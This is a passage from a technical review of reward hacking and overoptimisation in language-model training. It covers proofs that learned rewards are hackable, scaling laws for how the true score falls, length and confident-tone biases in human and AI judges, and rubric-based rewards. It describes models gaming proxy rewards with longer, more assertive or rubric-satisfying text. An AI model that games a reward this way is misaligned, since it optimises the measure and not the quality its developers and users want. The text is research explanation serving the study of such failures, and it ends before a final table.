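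| Always adequate | 1 | 1 |

The model with the lower true average has the higher proxy average. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the policy can assign any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This still holds when only policies that already do well are considered. A finite set of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model, always has useful unhackable proxies, but training searches a much larger set.

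Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable, but Skalse and colleagues point out that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. Under their definition, a reward is hackable if it ranks any pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never reach them. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

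*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which optimising a proxy counts as hacking if the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the model that training started from, but the optimised model gets a lower true reward than that model did. Suppose answers cannot exceed 24 sentences and training rewards only content. If the model started with 3-sentence answers, its true reward rises from 5.1 to 7.1, which is an improvement, though not the best possible. If it started with 12-sentence answers, its true reward falls from 8.9 to 7.1, which is hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for a method that corrects a proxy with feedback, and proves that optimising the corrected proxy does not make the model worse than it was before training.

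### How the true score rises and then falls

These theorems do not show how soon the damage begins in a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models based on GPT-3. Asking people to judge text throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

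The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain over the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

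Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less steeply. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

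Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's failure on text unlike its training data, where it can in effect ignore a relevant feature. If the proxy were instead the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy, though only half as fast if the noise had as much variance as the gold score. Such noise makes training less efficient but cannot explain a decline.

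They give the example of a reward model that learns from its data that longer answers are always better. In the example of the 12-sentence answer, this could happen even if labellers never made a mistake. If every answer they compared had 12 sentences or fewer, the longer one would always be better, and the data would not show that this stops being true beyond 12 sentences. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

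Their results also suggest that updating the proxy during training helps. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, the formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log(k), or about 2.3βd for ten rounds. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. If its score did not account for the reader's time, the score could keep rising while answers became tediously long. The gold score therefore measures the damage from copying the labels imperfectly, but not the damage from qualities the labels leave out.

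### What later experiments found

The same rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original model, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. When the limit on KL was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest.

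The team also tried correcting for length in the training objective. Win rates still rose and then fell, so training also exploited other flaws. This may be a case of reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from a reward shifts optimisation to another.

A recent study connects the safe distance to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

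√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Data is an expensive way to raise this limit, since ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to log M. By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 12%.

Imprecision can also be as bad as omission if the errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the risk depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If they become rare slowly (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the original model. Suppose the original model gives a certain useless response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000.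 Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence from the original model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have such errors, though they warn that future rewards might. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that measuring distance by Rényi divergence instead can prevent this unlimited inflation for a broad class of rewards.

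A small KL divergence does not prove safety in practice either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

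Lambert and Calandra note that people who work on reinforcement learning commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. In all these experiments, anyone who assumed this would have trained for too long.

Avoiding optimisation altogether would also be a mistake. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that for much more capable systems, a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. Even for these systems, they prove that a proxy with very little information about the true reward can be useful if the optimisation is weak enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

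### Rewarding each quality only up to a point

When a reward combines several scores, one score may stop being a good guide to quality while another is still useful, so a single stopping point may not suit them all. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each component its own threshold, called a proxy point.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured overlap with the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, an overall evaluation score rose and then fell. They then estimated the evaluation score for each combination of reward levels. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination differed from the levels at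 which the score had peaked when each reward was used alone. The best level for one reward therefore depends on the level of the other.

Ordinary training adds up the components with fixed weights, whereas the constrained version learns the weights during training. In the most successful variant, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while its average score on each component matches the threshold. The algorithm raises a component's weight when its score is below the threshold and lowers it when the score is above. The weight can become negative, so that further increases in the score count against the policy.

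This variant had a better evaluation score than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse, as did using the thresholds found for each component separately. The method therefore needs fairly accurate thresholds, and finding them requires some access to the true objective. The team had no human ratings, and the evaluation score averaged measures of word overlap and diversity, which are poor guides to the quality of open-ended writing.

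Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model, using the most cautious threshold from several runs. Moskovitz and colleagues could guarantee only that the average of the policies over training would approach a solution, and only under simplifying assumptions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a guarantee for the final policy, the one a developer would use.

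Thresholds on averages are a poor way to control length, though, because a model could meet an average target of 12 sentences by writing 22 for every simple question and 2 for every hard one. One alternative is to make the reward depend on the question. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a reward from length, repetition and relevance, varies it by type of query, and checks during training whether a gold model's score rises with the reward.

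## Collecting human comparisons of texts

A reward model can only learn about a quality if that quality affected people's choices between texts. The developer therefore has to decide who makes the comparisons, what they see and what they are asked. The classic example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers in the earlier work by Ziegler's team had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon's team put much more effort into getting labellers and researchers to agree.

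The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labellers and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers did a paid trial, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

For each comparison, a labeller read the two summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeller then compared the summaries with the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Each labeller also did some comparisons from a shared pool, so the team could measure how much labellers agreed. The project produced about 65,000 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelling.

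On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. In one hard case, a woman wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

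Two labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to 81% if the labellers' errors had been independent of each other. Labellers therefore tended to differ from the researcher on the same pairs, and extra labels cannot remove these shared disagreements. The team usually collected one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs. Removing choices that labellers were unsure about, or labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, did not improve the reward model.

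### Comparison or rating

A comparison does not record how good either text is, so one of two terrible summaries still wins. A simple choice also does not show how much better the preferred text is, though asking labellers how confident they are recovers some of this information. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song et al., 2023) examined 5,000 of OpenAI's comparisons. Labellers called one summary "definitely" better in 30% of them and "possibly" better in 26%. GPT-4 picked the same summary as the labeller in 81% of the definite cases and 61% of the possible ones.

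Ratings let researchers compare texts that nobody has read side by side. Stiennon's team used a seven-point scale for news summaries because its models' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparison difficult. But two people who think equally well of a text may rate it differently, one giving it a 5 and the other a 4.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) combined the two in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by showing people two texts at a time but asking them to rate each one separately. They did this because earlier research had found the best agreement when people saw several texts together and gave absolute ratings.

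### Whole texts, passages and comments

When people judge a whole text, they can take coherence into account, but their judgment does not identify the reason for it. If a 200-word answer loses because of one false sentence, the data show only that the whole answer lost. Asking people to mark passages locates the false sentence, but this works less well for a missing point or badly ordered paragraphs, because there is no single passage to mark.

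People can also correct a text or explain what is wrong with it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a comparison as the relative version of a rating, and a correction as the relative version of a demonstration. A correction therefore contains more information than a comparison, but the person giving it must be able to write a better version.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries, a model used the comments to improve the summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the improved versions. Readers preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the original summaries. The evidence is modest because each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, but 100 comments is very little data.

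An easier option is to ask people which features mattered to their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines these answers with ordinary comparisons and draws conclusions from what people leave out. In its example, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about its weight. Similarly, a reader who says they chose an answer because it is clear and short may not care that it is informal. This assumes that people know their reasons and mention all the important ones, which is doubtful for writing.

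### One verdict or several

When labellers give an overall verdict, each decides how to weigh accuracy against clarity or length, and may not weigh them as the developer wants. Hosking's team had one group of people rate 900 texts (summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5, and another group check them for ten kinds of error. The team then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had much smaller effects, though most developers would consider them serious.

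Asking about each quality separately helps, but the answers are not independent. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither of these depends on the prompt. They may have decided that the response was bad and then assumed it had other errors. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable annotators would reduce this effect.

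Separate scores also leave the developer to decide how to combine them. OpenAI listed six qualities roughly in order of importance in its instructions, but told labellers there were no firm rules for trading one off against another and that they would learn through practice and feedback.

### Lay readers and experts

Lay readers cost less than experts and are often closer to the eventual audience, but they can miss errors. In a second experiment, Hosking's team told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the paid online workers who read the texts. The researchers also checked a sample to estimate the true error rates. The workers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the text sounded assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the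 cautious texts.

The researchers were not neutral experts, since they had designed the experiment to test this effect. But the finding is worrying for training, because a model can adopt a confident tone much more easily than it can become more accurate. Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings at 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers naturally sound assured.

Experts and lay readers can also differ about style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduate-trained writers and three AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The study reports odds ratios, which are below 1 if readers favour the human text and above 1 if they favour the AI text.

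When the models worked only from a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writers' text, with odds ratios of 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality. Lay readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI text, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Lay readers also shifted toward the AI text. The researchers attribute the change largely to fine-tuning, which removed typical AI habits such as clichés.

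A developer trying to remove those habits would therefore have learned little from lay comparisons of the prompted texts and much more from expert ones. The gap between the two groups depends on the texts, so a developer can't assume that experts will always judge AI writing more harshly than lay readers do.

### What the instructions say about length

If the instructions don't mention length, each labeller has to guess how much the reader wants to know. OpenAI's instructions asked whether a summary was "short and to-the-point", but this came fifth of six qualities, below accuracy and clarity. The task also limited summaries to 48 tokens, and the researchers used only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Their models learned to write close to the upper limit.

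A length limit prevents extremely long texts but gives no reason to stop before reaching it. A general request for brevity could count against a long answer that the reader needs. It seems better to describe the reader and the purpose, for example "a parent who wants to answer a four-year-old's question about leaves", and to ask labellers whether each detail is useful to that person. They can then reject padding without rejecting answers that need to be long.

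### What people respond to

Researchers can also use finished comparisons to learn which features of a text people responded to. Hu's team applied the Bradley–Terry formula to features of summaries rather than whole summaries. Whenever one summary won, each of its distinctive features counted as beating each distinctive feature of the loser. The formula gives every feature a strength, and the chance that one feature beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

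The strongest feature was having the same purpose as the original post (such as asking for advice), at a strength of 0.074. Clarity, matching style and fluency came next. The weakest was having many invented facts, at 0.007. Being in the longest quarter by character count ranked eighth, at 0.034, and being in the shortest quarter scored 0.014. By these estimates, the longest category would beat the shortest about 71% of the time. Length mattered more in news summaries, where readers wanted more detail.

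This method can credit a feature with the effect of another feature that tends to occur with it. For example, short summaries often leave out important content, and the formula does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the missing content. The method also relies on GPT-4 to identify many of the features, and in a manual check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 extracted the facts correctly from 43.

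Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE, which compares people with models one feature at a time. For each feature, they calculated

score = (C − D) / (C + D + T).

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred text had more of the feature, D is the number in which it had less, and T is the number of ties. A score of 1 for length means that people always preferred the longer text, and a score of 0 means that they preferred the longer text as often as the shorter one.

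To find out what models favoured when writing, the researchers asked them for texts that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. They also had the models choose between existing texts. These are the scores for length:

| Task | People | GPT-4o choosing | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 |
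| Advice on academic life | 0.151 | 0.072 | 0.964 |
| Answers based on documents | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.965 |

Without ties, people's scores mean that they chose the longer text about 63%, 58% and 55% of the time. For summaries, they cared much more about matching the post's purpose (0.596) and level of formality (0.594) than about length. But GPT-4o made the supposedly better text longer in almost every pair. For a post about an unpaid gas bill, people preferred its 61-word summary to one of its top-scoring summaries, which had 93 words and mentioned that the writer was new to Reddit.

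Asking a model for a deliberately mediocre text is artificial, and the model can easily make the text worse by cutting it short. However, the researchers found that the models' ordinary responses most resembled their top-scoring ones. People also preferred GPT-4o's higher-scoring summary in 72% of pairs in a small test with 30 posts. A developer who looked only at that figure would not notice how heavily the model relied on length.

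Both studies began with a list of features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead trained a small neural network to find the ways in which paired responses typically differ, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices with

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Because length has its own term, β measures the effect of the feature at a given difference in length.

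They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. People generally liked direct answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences conflicted between datasets. Jokes helped a response in comparisons from Reddit and from LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred an answer with harmful content. A developer who combines these datasets may therefore train on contradictory choices.

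The features explained about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. They also matched people's written explanations in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which asks a language model to propose principles directly.

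A dataset of comparisons can't measure every preference people have. If both answers in every pair are formal, people's choices can't show whether they like informality. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, collected responses from 21 models, but the responses differed mostly in style and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. To learn what length people prefer, a developer has to show them short and long answers to the same question.

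### Whose judgement to use

One approach is to pool everyone's judgements. This reduces the effect of careless mistakes and gives a sensible default when the developer knows nothing about the reader. Pooling works best for qualities such as factual accuracy, which have a correct answer. Some people are better informed than others, so the judgements of those who can check the facts should count for more.

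Pooling works badly when people want different things, as the parent and the student do. Stiennon's team could treat its own judgement as the standard for summaries, but warned against doing so for more complex tasks where people disagree. It recommended that the groups a model affects help define good behaviour and work as labellers.

The other answer is to make the reward depend on the reader. In the Community Alignment data, Movva's team found that people differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, so a pooled reward would favour lists for everyone, including the estimated 18% who preferred paragraphs.

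The team then estimated this one preference separately for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%. Adapting to each reader can also reinforce their political views, so the researchers recommend limiting it to low-risk features such as formatting.

Length also seems a good candidate for adapting to the reader. A developer can do this without a separate model for each person by including a description of the reader in the prompt when collecting comparisons. The reward model then receives the same information as the labeller. But if someone uses the finished model without providing a description, the model has to infer one or respond with a question about the reader.

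### Checking a dataset for length

Before using a set of comparisons, a developer can count how often the longer text won, then repeat the count for pairs of similar length. Suppose that a dataset has 2,000 pairs:

| How much longer the longer text is | Pairs | Longer text won |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 400 | 51% |
| 10–50% | 900 | 60% |
| More than 50% | 700 | 70% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 62% |

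The longer text wins more often as the difference in length grows, and has almost no advantage when the lengths are similar. This suggests that people were responding to length or to something that comes with it, such as extra content. If the longer text had also won 62% of the pairs closest in length, a few extra words would probably not be the reason. One of the models might instead write better and also slightly longer texts, which the developer could check by repeating the count for each pair of models.

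The same method can test whether one model's advantage over another depends on length. If a model wins 70% of all comparisons but only 55% of those between texts of similar length, length may account for much of its advantage. The similar-length pairs might also come from easier questions, though, so it helps to check that they cover the same kinds of prompts as the full set.

Stiennon and colleagues used all of their pairs instead, by fitting

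log-odds that A wins = (a_A − a_B) + γ·log(length of A / length of B),

where a_A and a_B are the strengths of the two systems that wrote the summaries. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. People had preferred the largest trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, and this fell to about 65% after the correction. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

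Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. Labellers rated the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the published highlights 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and a similar correction reduced their advantage from 0.69 to 0.14. But when the researchers read the 20 cases that most favoured the three sentences, 13 of the highlights had left out a key point, so the extra length had often given readers something they needed.

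A more direct test is to edit a text and ask people to compare the two versions. Stiennon's team had labellers make small improvements to summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. That figure was only 76% for edits that shortened the summary. This could mean that people undervalue cuts, or that these edits were less helpful. To find out, a developer could add sentences to a text that repeat what it already says and see how often people choose the longer version.

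## Writing criteria for an AI judge

Instead of collecting human comparisons, a developer can write a rubric and have another language model, an AI judge, score each response on each criterion. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and the judge gives it a score of sᵢ, the reward is usually the weighted average

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the parent of a four-year-old asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One candidate is the 40-word answer that begins "Leaves are green because of chlorophyll". The other is this:

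> Many trees make red in autumn. Yellow shows when the green has gone. The red comes from sugar in the leaf. Days get shorter. The tree breaks the green down. The yellow was there all summer. That is why the green has gone.

A judge might score them as follows, out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | 40-word answer | Jumbled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the green goes | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains where the yellow and red come from | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
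| Uses words a small child knows | 0.2 | 6 | 10 |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward | | 9.2 | 10 |

The jumbled answer's facts come in no particular order and its last sentence doesn't follow from the one before, but it gets full marks because the rubric has no criterion for coherence. Suppose the developer adds one, and the judge gives the 40-word answer 10 for it and the jumbled answer 2. The better answer then comes out ahead if coherence counts for more than about 9% of the total. But someone had to notice the fault before the developer could add the criterion, and the developer now depends on the judge's sense of what is coherent.

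### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. For comparison, it also trained a model with a judge that rated each answer without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, the rating-only model scored 0.2489 and the best rubric-trained model 0.3194, a gain of 28%, according to Scale AI's summary of the paper. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy them. For the best rubric-trained model, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so the judge rather than a formula combined the criteria.

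Another drawback of fixed weights is that even a heavily weighted criterion can have no effect on training. Suppose four responses all score 10 for accuracy, which has a weight of 0.6, and differ only in tone, which has a weight of 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so accuracy cancels out and tone alone determines which responses training makes more likely. A criterion that no response meets also cancels out. Scale Labs found that many important criteria are met by every response or by none. Its method, POW3R, gives more weight during training to criteria that currently separate the model's responses, but keeps the original weights for evaluation. POW3R did better than the alternatives in 24 of 30 comparisons.

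### A rubric for each request

A ghost story and a letter to a bank need different criteria, and writing a rubric by hand for every request would take too long. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model Qwen3-32B write each rubric in three steps. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what a text looks like at each level of each quality. Merging prevents double counting. If a rubric of five equally weighted criteria included both "clear" and "easy to follow", clarity would get 40% of the weight.

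The reward is the number of points a text earns divided by the number available. Unusually, the writing model also sees the rubric, in training and in use. A small additional model writes a rubric for each new request, so the user only has to type the request.

The team first trained its writing models to imitate the best of five Qwen3-32B responses to each of 15,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts. On WritingBench, a collection of 1,000 writing requests, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.681 to 0.863 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.713 to 0.871. Both scored higher than Qwen3-32B (0.788), which had supplied the rubrics, the examples and the scores. The smaller model's score for meeting length requirements rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

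When the team generated the rubrics in one step instead of three, the smaller model's final score was 0.097 lower, so more than half of its improvement depended on generating them in three steps. WritingBench resembles the training because it also uses criteria that a language model generates for each request. But Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement persisted with other evaluators, including human experts.

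### Learning to judge from screenwriters

A developer can train the judge to find criteria instead of writing them. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and had professional screenwriters choose the better one in each pair. The screenwriters did not give reasons, so the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each pair for qualities such as plot coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then choose. The team kept an analysis only if Gemini made the same choice as the screenwriter regardless of which continuation came first.

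Only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed. Random guessing would have passed a quarter, so Gemini's analyses were a poor guide to what screenwriters liked. The team trained a smaller model on the analyses that passed, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with the screenwriter and −1 for disagreeing. Confident mistakes counted 1.5 times as much as usual, and confident correct answers half as much.

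The resulting judge agreed with human choices 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Despite this error rate, a 72-billion-parameter model that the team trained using the judge as a reward beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality. But the judge's training data also included pairs on which several AI models agreed, so it may have learned some of their shared preferences as well as the screenwriters'.

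### Judging as an easier task than writing

Like people, language models seem to be better at recognising good stories than at writing them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), small models wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to single attempts more than half of the time, even when the small model chose between only two stories. The advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the small model.

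This suggests that a model could improve by judging its own work. But with a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. The team also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion rose throughout the 200 training steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

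The team made two changes. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, now compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training also starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. For example, if a story beats 6 of its 7 rivals on the newest criterion, and 3 and 4 of them on two earlier ones, its reward is

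½ · 6/7 + ¼ · 3/7 + ¼ · 4/7 ≈ 0.68.

GPT-5.2 compared stories from a trained 4-billion-parameter model with the original model's:

| Criteria | Judge's method | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Absolute scores | 57.5% |
| One at a time | Absolute scores | 55.7% |
| All at once | Comparisons | 69.6% |
| One at a time | Comparisons | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from using comparisons for stories and from adding criteria gradually for health advice. On the HealthBench questions whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the full method improved the score by 25.4%, gradual criteria with absolute scores by 23.9%, and a fixed rubric by 7.5%. The researchers point out that a judge can more easily check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot, so absolute scores are more reliable for health advice.

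Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is much stronger human evidence than most work on rubrics offers. The automatic scores were less consistent. On another benchmark, with Claude 4.5 Opus as the judge, the trained model won 59.2% of comparisons with the original model, but its rubric score fell from 40.8 to 40.0.

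Pairwise comparison requires many judgments, since eight stories form 28 pairs and the judge has to compare each pair on every active criterion. It also doesn't remove the judge's biases. If a judge likes longer stories, an absolute score stops rewarding extra length once it reaches its maximum. But because a comparison always has a winner, the longer story can keep winning however long both have become.

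### Judges that prefer AI prose

These methods all need a judge that can tell good writing from bad. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether language models can do this for computer-science papers. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge scored with a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each section, the AI version won every time.

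In early tests without a target length, the models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. Setting a length removed that advantage, but the judges still preferred the AI text.

This shows a problem only if the originals were better. *On Slop*, a LessWrong post about AI writing, reports a smaller test that compares an AI judge directly with a human reader. The author ranked human text against AI rewrites without knowing which was which and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the AI judge preferred it in 5%. This was one person's taste, but it fits with Shaib and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 agreed with copy-editors about slop no better than chance. The post's author guesses that the judge learned to write in the style it was supposed to penalise, and so takes that style for good writing.

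A developer who trains a model with such a judge will get more of the prose the judge rates highly. Reversing the judge's choices wouldn't help much, because the draft it rates lowest may contain an obvious mistake.

### Revising the rubric until experts win

Meta's solution, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), starts from the assumption that prize-winning novels, well-written papers and Wikipedia's best articles are better than what current models write, so if a rubric scores the AI text higher, the rubric must be wrong.

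The initial prompt had a language model write a rubric listing the specific claims, methods and results that a section should convey. This rewarded AI sections that summarised the entire paper and penalised human sections that left details to other sections. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then revised the prompt in steps. At each step it received the average scores and the cases where the human text did worst against the AI text, and was instructed to widen the gap in favour of the human text "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

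The team used eight papers for the revisions and five others to check them. On those five, the human text initially scored 4.2 points lower than the AI text on a ten-point scale. After five revisions, the human text scored 2.76 points higher, mostly because the AI text's score had fallen from 7.6 to 2.7.

The revised prompt gives 35–40% of the weight to staying within the section's purpose, 25–30% to selecting the right material, 15–20% to concision and 10–15% to precision. One minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the purpose score to 5 out of 10. An abstract must not describe methods or give exact results, though many good abstracts do. The purpose criterion may therefore separate these authors from AI models better than it separates good abstracts from bad ones.

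To check that the rubrics measured quality, the team applied them to human papers of different standards. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. This is encouraging, but another AI model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had rated the papers. Even the poor papers outscored GPT-5.6, which could mean that the rubrics partly reward human style, whether or not it is good.

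### What the training achieved

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. To compute the score, a program multiplies the weighted average by a length factor. The factor is 1 if the section has between 88% and 115% of the original's word count, and it falls to zero at 68% and 135%. If the original has 300 words, a section of 264 to 345 words keeps its full weighted average, and one of 405 words scores zero.

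After training, the team revised the rubrics again to find faults in the newly trained model, and repeated the process. It trained on the rubrics from rounds 1 and 2 and kept those from round 3 for testing. GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, on a scale where the human text gets 10:

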